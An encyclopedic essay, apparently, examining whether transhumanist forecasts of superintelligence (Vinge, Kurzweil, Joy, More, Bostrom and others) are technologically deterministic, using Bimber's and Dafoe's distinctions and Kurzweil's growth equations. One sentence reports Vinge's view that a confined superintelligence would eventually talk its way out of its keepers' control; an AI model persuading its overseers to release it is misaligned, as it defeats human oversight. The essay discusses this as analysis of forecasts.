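# Technological determinism in transhumanist forecasts of superintelligence

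## What makes a forecast technologically deterministic?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, largely outside human choice, and shapes society more than society shapes it. Some transhumanist writers apply a version of this view to artificial intelligence (AI). They forecast that computing, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics will merge and produce machines far more capable than people, and that no government, company or public can prevent this. Other transhumanists expect the same machines but think people could still decide not to build them. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from using evidence about whether such machines are likely to answer whether people could choose not to build them, or the reverse.

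Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to extend human lifespan, abilities and well-being far beyond present limits. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, and the philosopher Max More gave it its modern sense in 1990. Its practical programme is human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities above the normal range rather than to treat illness. A drug that slows dementia is a treatment, but it would be an enhancement if it let a healthy student remember more than healthy people ordinarily can. Neither transhumanism nor enhancement implies determinism. Huxley wrote that the human species can transcend itself "if it wishes", which leaves the outcome to human choice.

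Convergence is the merging of several technologies so that progress in each speeds up the others, as when faster computers make it cheaper to read genomes. Forecasters group the technologies as GNR (genetics, nanotechnology, and robotics, including AI) or NBIC (nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology, and cognitive science). Many of them expect convergence to end in superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, so a program that excels only at chess does not qualify. The singularity is a forecast period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee or control. Its best-known forecaster, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, bases his forecast on a "law of accelerating returns", the thesis that technological progress speeds itself up and so grows exponentially or faster.

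### Bimber's three senses

*Technological or Media Determinism* (Chandler, 1995), a guide for media students, describes technological determinism as a mono-causal doctrine, in which technology alone explains change in everything else. According to Chandler, the American economist Thorstein Veblen apparently coined the phrase. Chandler warns that modern sociologists often use it as an insult, which is one reason its meaning has drifted.

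The political scientist Bruce Bimber tried to define technological determinism in a chapter of *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection edited by the historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx. He found that writers used the term to mean three different things.

On the normative account, technology seems to run by itself because people judge everything by efficiency and productivity and have stopped asking political and ethical questions. A laboratory director who sees no need to justify pursuing greater machine capability would fit this description.

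The nomological account (from the Greek *nomos*, law) is much stronger. It posits a law-like link between technological causes and social effects, so that the state of technology and the laws of nature allow society only one course, whatever people want. Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam mill the industrial capitalist fits this account if read in isolation.

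On the unintended-consequences account, people do choose, but they don't control the results. Car buyers wanted to travel more easily, but their purchases also led to smog and sprawling suburbs.

Bimber then took both words of the phrase literally. A theory counts as determinism only if its outcome does not depend on human will, and as technological only if technology causes that outcome. The normative account fails because it attributes the outcome to people's values, which can change. The unintended-consequences account fails because a result nobody foresaw may still have been avoidable. Only the nomological account meets both conditions. Bimber, who used the long dispute over Marx as his test case, thought that a theory of history strict enough to meet that account's standard would be implausible. He advised scholars to drop the language of determinism when discussing technology's effects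 on society.

Bimber's classification is useful even to someone who ignores that advice, because it shows how to reply to a forecast. If a forecaster says that superintelligence is coming because companies care only about profit and states only about power, the account is normative in Bimber's sense, and the natural reply is to ask whether legislation or voters could change what companies and states pursue. If the forecaster says instead that the existing stock of computers and knowledge leads to superintelligence by a law of history, the reply has to address that law.

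### Arrival and effects

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later worked on AI governance, thought the term "technological determinism" was worth keeping. In 2015 he complained that critics mostly used it to dismiss claims, and he proposed a typology in which determinism is a range of positions that differ in degree along two dimensions. One is autonomy, the extent to which technology develops independently of what people intend. The other is social shaping, the extent to which technology, once it exists, changes how people live.

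Technology can strongly shape society even if its development has little autonomy. Inventors might be entirely free in what they devise, for example, while their inventions rearrange everyone else's life. Technical discoveries might also follow a fixed order everywhere while each society puts them to its own uses, in which case autonomy would be strong and shaping weak. "Superintelligence will arrive whatever we do" is a claim about autonomy, while "Superintelligence will end paid work" is a claim about shaping. A person could believe the second claim and still think that nobody has to build superintelligence.

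Popular definitions tend to cover only one of these. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher danah boyd summarizes determinism as "if x, then y", meaning that if we do something, a particular outcome is inevitable. Her examples are the predictions that social media will connect the world and that it will destroy democracy. Both concern effects, and the "if" leaves open whether to build social media at all.

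Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) cites US senator Bernie Sanders's October 2025 video lecture on AI and jobs as an example of determinism, because he describes AI as a force acting on Americans from outside. But Sanders also proposes higher taxes on the wealthy and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and insists that such measures can prevent the harm. The charge of determinism is fair only to his assumption that the technology will arrive, since he treats its effects as a matter for politics.

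### Social construction and the question of scale

The main rival to determinism is social constructivism, the view that groups and interests select among possible designs. Ibo van de Poel's *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (2020) gives the sociologist Wiebe Bijker's model as an early example. In this model, social groups interpret the same artefact differently, each interpretation suggests a different path for development, and the path taken depends on whose interpretation wins. The standard case is the bicycle. Athletic young men in the 1870s saw the high-wheeled machine as a thrilling test of nerve, but many women and older riders thought it dangerous, and designs with lower wheels answered their objections. The bicycle's mechanics did not determine in advance which group manufacturers would serve.

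Constructivists differ over how far to take this. Philip Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* distinguishes strong constructivism, mild constructivism and actor-network theory. Strong constructivists explain a technology wholly by the social processes around it. Mild constructivists allow that an artefact has properties and effects of its own, and actor-network theorists trace networks of people and things without giving either priority. Van de Poel criticises Bijker's model for giving technical feasibility no independent place. This gap is serious for superintelligence, since no agreement among social groups could produce a machine that physics or computer science ruled out.

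Academics now largely favor constructivism over technological determinism. In *Acting Upon Us*, Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write that science and technology studies, the field that examines how science and technology develop within societies, has "conclusively rejected" technological determinism. But they define determinism as the claim that technology *alone* shapes society, so this rejection doesn't apply to a graded claim like Dafoe's.

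Dafoe suggested that both camps may be right at different scales of analysis. In *Does Technology Drive History?*, the historian Thomas Misa had similarly observed that deterministic claims come naturally to people who write about whole societies over long periods. Those claims fail when someone studies a single workshop, but a study that narrow also misses the large trends. The bicycle's year-by-year history, for example, is full of quarrels and abandoned designs, yet over a century nearly all industrial countries, across several continents, acquired cheap pedal-driven vehicles of much the same shape. Similarly, one AI company's board may decide which system to release this spring and still have little influence on what machines can do in thirty years. Dafoe proposed that military and economic competition produces the large-scale pattern.

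Time matters as well as scale. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, argued that young technological systems are open to social influence and that mature ones acquire "momentum" from the money, equipment and careers tied up in them. Van de Poel connects this with a dilemma David Collingridge formulated in 1980. Early on, people could steer a technology but do not know enough about its effects, and by the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily. On this view, people may be able to choose otherwise at first but have almost no ability to do so later.

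### Possible, likely, eventual, unavoidable

Van de Poel lists some sayings that keep determinism alive in everyday talk, among them "technological progress is inevitable" and "new technologies will eventually be used anyway". Sentences like these are hard to assess because they slide between claims of very different strength. About superintelligence there are at least four:

1. *Possible.* Nothing in the laws of nature prevents a superintelligence from existing.
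2. *Likely.* If present policies, investment and incentives continue, someone will probably build one by some stated date.
3. *Eventual.* If research continues, someone will build one sooner or later.
4. *Unavoidable.* Someone will build one whatever people choose.

The claim that superintelligence is likely is a conditional forecast of what will happen if present policies, investment and incentives continue. The claim that it will arrive eventually is also conditional, but it has no date and its only condition is that research continues. The claim that it is unavoidable is an inevitability claim, which means that choice affects at most the timing.

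Suppose a traffic engineer tells the council of a town with one bridge that, if it builds no new road, the morning crossing will take forty minutes in ten years, up from twenty-five today. She is 95 per cent sure that building no road would lead to this delay, and the council asked for the forecast precisely because it can change that condition. If it builds the road and the traffic flows, she was not wrong. To call the forty-minute crossing inevitable, she would need to examine the other options as well, such as a toll or a better bus service, and find the same delay under every option.

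Let S be the arrival of superintelligence and P(S | *a*) the probability of S if people follow course of action *a*. A conditional forecast gives a value for one course, such as P(S | present policy) = 0.95. An inevitability claim says that P(S | *a*) is close to 1 for *every* course people could actually follow. Raising the estimate for present policy from 0.95 to 0.99 gives no information about the other courses. A campaigner for a worldwide ban may well accept the 0.99 estimate, and is probably campaigning because she thinks superintelligence is so likely under present policy.

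The inevitability claim cannot be tested until it is clear how much delay it allows and who counts as "people." If a treaty could delay superintelligence by five centuries, "inevitable" might still be correct, but it would mean little to anyone deciding on the treaty. And even if no company or country could prevent superintelligence by acting alone, all of them together might be able to.

A claim that a technology is inevitable rules out relinquishment as a lasting solution. Relinquishment is a deliberate decision not to develop a technology or some dangerous part of it. The claim still leaves room for differential technological development, because slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones changes the order and timing of inventions without trying to stop technology as a whole.

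Readers often overlook the conditions on which a model depends. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines several recent AI scenarios and finds them largely deterministic. One of them, a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach a singularity, "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Jedlička objects that real societies would disrupt the process, for example through political conflict. This is a persuasive criticism of the model's realism, but it does not show that Ishizaki and Sugiyama think a singularity is inevitable, since they stated their assumption. Jedlička himself says that he uses "determinism" partly for a method of building scenarios that favours technical momentum, and a person can use that method without thinking that opposition would fail.

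Forecasts can also affect the conditions they assume. A forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true partly because people believe it and act on it. For example, when depositors believe that a bank will collapse, their withdrawals may bring it down. If a forecast of superintelligence works this way, people's belief in the forecast would be one of the causes of superintelligence.

### When nobody decided

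No driver chose the jam on the bridge. It resulted from each driver's choice to drive to work, and the council could have decided otherwise by building the road or charging a toll. Many arguments for technological inevitability start from the fact that nobody chose an outcome and wrongly conclude that nobody could have chosen a different one. Langdon Winner, a political theorist of technology, preferred to speak of "technological somnambulism", in which people sleepwalk through changes in the conditions of their lives. This metaphor leaves open the possibility that people could wake up and start choosing.

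It is as easy to make the opposite mistake of assuming that people can control a technology because they make it. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) objected to talk of ineluctable forces and historical laws on the ground that human choices govern the development and adoption of technologies. Human beings do make every technology, but they also make traffic jams, and a town with no council might have no way of ending one. The test is whether some person or body can make the decision and enforce it. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, compares a new technology to an open door. People open it when they invent something, and then decide whether to walk through. Anyone claiming inevitability therefore has to show that choice would fail both at invention and at use.

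None of this depends on whether human beings have free will. Philosophers use "determinism" for the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens afterwards, including human decisions. If that thesis is true, it is true whether governments ban AI research or fund it, so it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Nor does it make decisions pointless. The Stoics, who believed in universal fate, had to answer the "lazy argument" that if fate has settled that a sick man will recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, so he need not call one. Chrysippus replied that fate may have settled both the recovery and the call to the doctor that brings it about. The claim that superintelligence is unavoidable is like the claim that the patient's fate would be the same with or without the doctor. Supporting it takes evidence that bans, treaties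 and funding cuts would all fail, which no general theory of the will can supply.

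## Who forecast the convergence, and how much choice did they leave?

### Vinge's conditional certainty

At least one influential forecaster, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, argued that bans would fail. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

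Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large network, together with its users, might "wake up". People might become so closely linked to their computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Any one would be enough, and having four gave him another reason for confidence.

He was less sure that a singularity was possible at all. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, a minority of participants estimated that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assume, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, he wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and the singularity might never come.

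Vinge was unsure whether superintelligence was possible, but he thought nobody could prevent it if it was: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that research would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat, because whoever banned an advance would only ensure that a rival got it first. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, was more modest in the 1960s, when he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Good was wrong about the date, but he gave a probability and did not say that people were powerless to change it.

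Vinge left people some choice over how superintelligence would arrive. He wrote that because they start the process, they have some freedom over its "initial conditions", though they may not know which choices are right. He did not think they could keep a superintelligence locked up, since a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. He did not trust built-in rules either, because competitors would prefer the more capable machines without them. He suggested putting more work into amplifying human intelligence, for example by letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He had hoped that this route would prove clearly safer, but admitted that it had not. Enhanced individuals might form a "sinister elite", and they would still have an evolved habit of treating competition as deadly.

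### Kurzweil's two dates and three revolutions

*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002) is a long written dialogue in which the two men compared their expectations. Kurzweil gave two dates, which readers often confuse. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge conversing with a person and a machine could not tell which was which. He had just made a public bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. He expected the singularity around 2045, because he thought biotechnology, nanotechnology, computing and brain research would need the extra years to mature.

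He based the earlier date on two estimates. The first was that the computing power of one human brain would cost a thousand dollars around 2023. The second was that scientists would understand all of the brain's several hundred regions before 2030. By his count, they had already modelled a couple of dozen.

In *The singularity is near*, Kurzweil (2005) kept both dates and gave a chapter to the convergence of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He explained there how each of the three revolutions prepares the next, and in the article *Reinventing humanity* he called them "overlapping". He put the forecast more simply in *So what is the singularity?* (Kurzweil, 2005), a question-and-answer piece explaining his books. Machines would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within a quarter of a century, then "soar past it".

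Genetics comes first, since biologists were already learning to switch genes off and grow replacement tissue. But evolution built the body from a narrow range of materials, and neurons signal far more slowly than electronic circuits. Nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, avoids those limits. Robotics also needs nanotechnology, both for denser computers and for machines the size of blood cells that could travel through the brain's capillaries and map it from inside. Engineers would use the map to build human-level AI, which is mainly what Kurzweil meant by robotics. That AI would then design better nanotechnology and better AI.

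Kurzweil expected full molecular manufacturing around 2025, a few years before human-level AI, but nobody has achieved it. AI has advanced anyway, on conventional chips and without a map of the brain to copy. In the dialogue, Kurzweil had said that reverse engineering the brain was only one way to reach strong AI, so AI's progress without a brain map does not count against his date for machine intelligence. It does weaken his account of convergence, in which the three revolutions depend on one another.

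Ray Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, again kept his forecast dates of 2029 and 2045. In a passage that Human Life Review quotes, he predicts that by 2045 nanotechnology will connect human brains to "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud". He calls this merger of people with AI the singularity, so the superintelligences he forecasts for 2045 include enhanced human beings.

Kurzweil told More that halting technological progress is "essentially impossible". He said that two world wars and the Cold War had not slowed the underlying trends, and that the Great Depression had caused only a slight deviation. He compared legal and ethical obstacles to stones in a river that the water flows around.

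He gave two reasons. The first is that technological evolution continues biological evolution and obeys the same laws, with each stage supplying the tools for the next. Bimber called this kind of account nomological, and whether it holds depends largely on what can be proved from the growth curves. The second is that the "ethos" of progress is too deeply ingrained in civilization to be stopped. But an ethos is a set of values, and people have abandoned deeply ingrained values before. By Bimber's test, the second reason does not support determinism.

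### A forecast with a budget attached

In the United States, convergence also became a proposal for public spending. Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), which grew out of a workshop that the foundation and the Department of Commerce held in December 2001. The report popularized the abbreviation NBIC (nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science).

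Its case for convergence starts with the fact that cells, computer chips and nerve tissue all have working parts a few billionths of a metre across, so instruments that can measure and build at that size are useful in all of these fields. Cognitive science would show which improvements to the mind were worth attempting, and the other three fields would supply the means. The contributors looked forward to direct links between brains and machines, wearable sensors that monitor health, bodies that resist ageing and stress, and better ways for people to learn and work in groups, but superintelligence was not among the main goals.

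Roco and Bainbridge thought people could realise such visions within about twenty years if the country made the right decisions and investments. They recommended that the federal government make converging technologies for human performance a national research priority. Their forecast is unusual because it depends on the policy they were urging readers to adopt. If they had believed that convergence would arrive on schedule whatever the government did, they could still have argued for spending money to get there before other countries, but not to make convergence happen.

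By 2022, when the twenty years ended, only a few dozen people had used a brain implant to control a computer, nearly all of them patients in clinical trials. It is hard to say how far this counts against the forecast, since its authors could reply that the United States never made the full investment. A European expert group commissioned to respond to the American programme wanted society to choose goals first and then technologies.

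### Joy, Kurzweil and relinquishment

Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, accepted most of Kurzweil's technical forecast but drew the opposite practical conclusion. Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had become alarmed after meeting Kurzweil at a conference in 1998. He expected that by 2030 engineers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for the intelligent robots Kurzweil described.

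He feared self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered microbe or microscopic robot can copy itself. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, whereas he thought a small group could misuse genetics, nanotechnology or robotics with knowledge alone.

Joy settled on relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, after rejecting two alternatives. He thought emigrating into space would abandon most of humanity, and our problems might follow us there. Defensive shields, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, might in his view be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop.

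His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the international conventions of 1972 on biological weapons and 1993 on chemical ones. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder this time. Companies develop these technologies for profit, and the same work serves civilian and military purposes, so inspectors would have to enter private laboratories on a scale never tried before. Companies would need new protection for their trade secrets, everyone would lose some privacy, and scientists would have to be willing to report one another.

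Some of Bill Joy's language sounds determinist. He wrote that humanity was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", and he quoted Thoreau's remark that the railroad rides upon us. But he was describing what happens while nobody tries to direct technology. He thought people could still change course, though the last chance was approaching fast, and he ended by saying the outcome was "not yet decided".

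Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied to Joy six months later. He agreed that the technologies were feasible and dangerous, and said he had often defended Joy against people who thought them impossible. He said they differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad a field people should give up. He thought it was neither desirable nor feasible to renounce all technology, as the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski wanted, and that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was also untenable.

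Kurzweil supported this with several arguments. He asked whether we should tell people with cancer that we are cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the science. That is a reason not to relinquish biotechnology, but it has no bearing on whether we could. His other arguments concern feasibility. He argued that nanotechnology has no central programme to shut down, because it results from thousands of separate projects making their products smaller. A prohibition would drive research underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. Giving up technological advance would also be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations", a phrase he used again in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*.

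The economic argument is strong against a company or country stopping alone, but much weaker against the agreement Joy wanted, under which all of them would stop. The argument about underground research is a stronger objection to his proposal because it follows from his own premise. If dangerous work needs only knowledge and a small laboratory, inspectors will have great trouble finding it. This argument is weaker for technologies that depend more on large, visible facilities.

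In *The Singularity Is Near* Kurzweil went further and argued that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop the acceleration of these technologies, and that even this would probably fail to remove the dangers, because the research that survived in secret would favour destructive uses. This is his best-known objection to broad relinquishment, and many readers will find it a persuasive reason not to try. But if a world dictatorship could stop the technology, its arrival is not inevitable, and Kurzweil has moved from saying that nobody can prevent it to saying that prevention would require too great a sacrifice. Someone who thought superintelligence likely to kill everyone might judge that sacrifice differently, or might look harder for a way to prevent it that required less.

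Kurzweil accepted a narrow kind of relinquishment. He endorsed a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would not build devices able to replicate in the natural environment. He also liked a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which replicating machines must fetch their instructions from a secure central server, so that they cannot reproduce without permission. His other safeguards were regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance. He was encouraged by the example of computer viruses, whose harm he estimated at less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. His position therefore implies that people can refuse some technically possible designs, though he denied that they can refuse a whole field.

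### More's objection to waiting

Max More's reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, was harsher than Kurzweil's. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and said coercive enforcement would turn it into a dystopia. He still stopped short of determinism, telling Kurzweil two years later that he thought a transition to a posthuman condition was highly likely but did "not see it as inevitable".

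These positions are compatible. More thought that people were unlikely to prevent superintelligence by treaty, but that they could still fail to reach it through neglect or disaster. In the 2002 dialogue he named biological warfare, a meteorite strike and a cultural revolt against change as ways the future might go wrong, and he insisted that success would take vast amounts of work and some luck. His view leaves more to human effort than Kurzweil's does, but it offers little encouragement to someone who wants a ban.

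More and Kurzweil differed over dates as well as inevitability. More's best guess for the transition was around the middle of the century, at the earliest 2020 and probably no later than 2100. He expected it a little later than Kurzweil did because social and psychological resistance might delay it by a couple of years or by as many as twenty. Kurzweil thought their estimates were perhaps only five years apart. When Kurzweil played down the chance of a cultural revolt, More agreed that one was unlikely to succeed worldwide, but said he had raised it to challenge "the idea that progress is inevitable rather than simply highly likely". He thought the distinction mattered most to people who would die because of a local or temporary failure, such as a patient who dies because religious conservatives have delayed stem-cell research.

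More also doubted that a law describing progress in computing could describe history as a whole. Businesses had used computers for decades before the machines visibly raised productivity in the 1990s, because companies had to reorganise first. He saw the same thing in his consulting work, where expensive software for managing customer relations often failed because nobody had changed the staff's incentives. He argued that the slower parts of society hold back the faster ones. Kurzweil denied this, and pointed out that farmers who still plough with oxen have not slowed down Intel.

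Both could be right, since Kurzweil was talking about invention and More mainly about what invention does to people's lives. *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) extends the same doubt to convergence itself. It quotes More calling the singularity "a little bit too 'singular'", because it seems to assume that all the technologies take off together at the same pace. He expected a surge that might trail off. He was still pursuing the subject in 2025, when he began a series of essays with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity".

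More's moral objection was to what he called "Passive Singularitarians". He feared that people would treat the singularity as a kind of religious rapture, a sudden salvation arriving on a known date through the work of others. He already knew advocates of life extension who neither exercised nor ate well, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died. Joy had described a similar passivity in himself after reading Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, when he felt that the nanotechnological future was "perhaps inevitable" and that it made no sense to stay up all night working towards it. Kurzweil said that he shared More's dislike of passivity, which was consistent with his view that people could still influence whether the technology went badly wrong.

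### Hughes on the inheritance of progress

In *Problems of Transhumanism*, the sociologist James Hughes (2010) argued that the movement contradicts itself because it inherited from the Enlightenment both a faith that progress is inevitable and a scientific outlook that supports "only uncertainty". His clearest example of the faith is the Marquis de Condorcet, whose last book, published posthumously in 1795, declared human progress "independent of any power that might wish to halt it", provided that no general cataclysm deprived humanity of its faculties and resources. To illustrate the uncertainty, Hughes cites the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, who warned in 1888 that evolution can move downward as easily as upward.

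Hughes thought only some transhumanists made this mistake. He read More's principle of "perpetual progress" as a goal, but named the biophysicist Gregory Stock and the futurist John Smart among those who had revived the older faith. He thought the movement had grown more cautious after the dot-com crash of 2000. His best evidence is a change to the Transhumanist Declaration, the movement's statement of principles. The 1998 version included a warning against technophobia and "unnecessary prohibitions". In 2009, at the urging of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the board of Humanity+ replaced that passage with a statement that "not all change is progress" and a call for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". Hughes, a board member, voted for the change.

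In the journal paper *Contradictions from the Enlightenment Roots of Transhumanism*, Hughes set this tension beside several others the movement inherited, such as the one between democracy and rule by experts. A writer in The New Atlantis welcomed his middle position but complained that he never explained why fatalism is so common among transhumanists. The complaint is only partly fair, because Hughes had suggested that belief in progress is Christian expectation in secular form, and that the idea of a coming millennium has attracted people in many civilisations. He thought this produces typical errors, among them certainty of utopia, certainty of doom, and a belief that human effort makes no difference. He accused Kurzweil of the first and the last. But he did not say why these errors should be more common among transhumanists than among other people who follow technology.

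The accusation against Kurzweil also combines two claims, because Hughes uses "inevitable progress" to mean both that the technology will come and that it will make life better. Huxley's point about evolution counts against the second claim, since it concerns whether change is improvement, but it has much less force against a forecast that machines will keep getting more powerful. Kurzweil was not certain of the second claim. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

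### Bostrom's conjecture

The most carefully worded claim in this literature is Nick Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture", from *The Future of Humanity* (2007). Bostrom conjectures that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If superintelligence is possible and is a capability of this kind, then in the notation used earlier, P(S | *a*) is close to 1 for every course *a* on which broad research continues indefinitely. Bostrom's conjecture doesn't include a date.

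The reasoning is that later researchers have more ways to reach a given capability. If a society declines to fund one line of work, improvements in general knowledge and instruments may still let someone reach the same capability indirectly, or may make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort" succeeds. Bostrom compared long-range prediction to predicting a traveller's progress. It may be hard to say where she will be after one hour but easy to say that she will have arrived after five.

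Bostrom also explained how the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of research to reach. Or a capability might depend on a single technology that people could develop but never do, even though science continues. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second case. The conjecture therefore assumes, rather than proves, that such a ban would fail. Bostrom does give a reason to expect that a ban would become harder to maintain the longer other research continued.

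Bostrom distanced himself from determinism. He wrote that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or not at all, and that people who obtain a capability may never use it. The order in which technologies arrive, the laws around them and the choices of individuals could all change the result.

Bostrom had proposed differential technological development in his 2001 essay on human extinction. He doubted that any ban on a commercially valuable technology could be fully effective in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, so he advised governments to try to influence the order in which technologies arrived. For instance, defences against hostile nanotechnology should be ready before many states could build the weapons. This advice is consistent with the conjecture, because if all the important capabilities will come eventually,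 their order is one of the main things left to decide.

### Why activists need the future to be open

Some transhumanists set out to bring the singularity about, or to make sure that it went well. Singularity activism of this kind only makes sense if action changes something, and it helps to be exact about what. Let G be an outcome that is good for people. For any course of action *a*:

P(G | *a*) = P(S | *a*) × P(G | S, *a*) + P(not S | *a*) × P(G | not S, *a*)

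If superintelligence is unavoidable, P(S | *a*) is 1 whatever people do, and the second half of the sum is zero. An activist can then improve the outcome only by raising P(G | S, *a*), the chance that things go well once superintelligence exists, which may include delaying it until people are better prepared. Vinge's talk of initial conditions is consistent with this. But someone who works to prevent superintelligence altogether, or to create it when it would otherwise not exist, must believe that P(S | *a*) depends on what people do.

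In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a contributor to SL4, a mailing list for singularity enthusiasts, complained that Kurzweil had reduced the singularity to "the ordinary progress of technology", with industry producing superhuman AI "exactly on track" and the new minds doing nothing except keeping his curves in place. For this writer and for Vinge, the singularity was whatever followed from greater-than-human intelligence, "however and wherever it arises". It might arise in one small project, and then what the project's members did would matter a great deal.

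Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, reversed his position on superintelligence without becoming a determinist. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes him as an early evangelist for superintelligence who later changed his mind radically. He once wanted to hasten it and now wants governments to stop it, and both aims assume that people can affect whether it arrives. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also treats building it as conditional.

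Activism is also compatible with a belief in inevitability if timing matters. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, holds that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, and has called for delaying it until 2040. This is an inevitability claim by the definition used here, yet the foundation thinks the years gained are worth a large political effort.

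### Where the charge of determinism fits

The charge of technological determinism does not apply to Joy, More, Hughes or Yudkowsky, though they disagree about almost everything else. It does not apply to the NBIC report either, because its editors were asking for the funding that their forecast depended on. They may have been far too optimistic about what that funding would achieve, but they did not treat the outcome as inevitable.

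The determinist label fits Bostrom in part. His conjecture implies that, in the very long run, technology has a great deal of what Dafoe called autonomy, because the same capabilities appear whichever path researchers take. But the conjecture is conditional, and he presented it as something that could turn out to be false, so it doesn't prove that superintelligence is coming.

Vinge and Kurzweil were determinists about the arrival of superintelligence, though not about everything that follows. Vinge thought people could influence how the singularity began, and Kurzweil wrote that the story of the century "has not yet been written". But both held that no realistic decision could keep superintelligence from being built, so their arguments must cover possible bans and treaties as well as present policy. Vinge argues that competition would drive development anyway. Kurzweil also appeals to competition,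 but he relies mainly on a set of growth curves that, he says, neither war nor depression has bent.

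## Do exponential trends show that superintelligence cannot be prevented?

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) offers a theory of why his growth curves keep rising, first in words and then as a small mathematical model. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he treats the law as proof that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable". The model gives some support to "likely" but none to "inevitable", because one of its variables is how much money people spend on computing.

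### The equations

Kurzweil claims that technology continues biological evolution, with each stage supplying the tools for the next. In his account, as the process becomes more productive, it attracts more resources, which speed it up further. He estimates that the overall pace of technology doubles every ten years, so he forecasts that the twenty-first century will see roughly twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of 2000. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times that pace add up to 20,460 years of progress.

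His model of computing begins with three quantities. V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, W is the accumulated knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that people add to knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power, since better computers help them design the next ones:

V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂V

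The second equation appears in the essay as an equivalent integral. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W. In this version of the model, W grows in proportion to its own size, so it grows exponentially, like savings at compound interest, and has a fixed doubling time. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, has the same form.

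Kurzweil's data rose faster. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. To explain the quickening he added a fourth quantity, N, which he defined as "Expenditures for computation". Money spent multiplied by computing power per unit of money gives the total amount of computation, and he assumed that knowledge grows in proportion to that total. Writing *a* for the product of the two constants:

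dW/dt = aNW

The solution is W = W₀ exp(a × total spending so far), where W₀ is the knowledge people start with. If N stays constant, total spending rises in a straight line and knowledge grows exponentially. If N grows exponentially, the growth rate of knowledge also grows exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth.

Kurzweil made an algebra error in 2001. The formula he derived has an exponent that rises with the square of time, which is faster than exponential but slower than double exponential. He solved the equation correctly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The error did not affect his dates for computing power, which come from a separate formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines.

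### What happens if people spend less

Kurzweil assumes that spending, N, grows "at its own exponential rate", but nothing in the model determines it. N is the total that companies, governments and customers decide to spend on computing, so taxes, laws, interest rates and changes of mind can all alter it.

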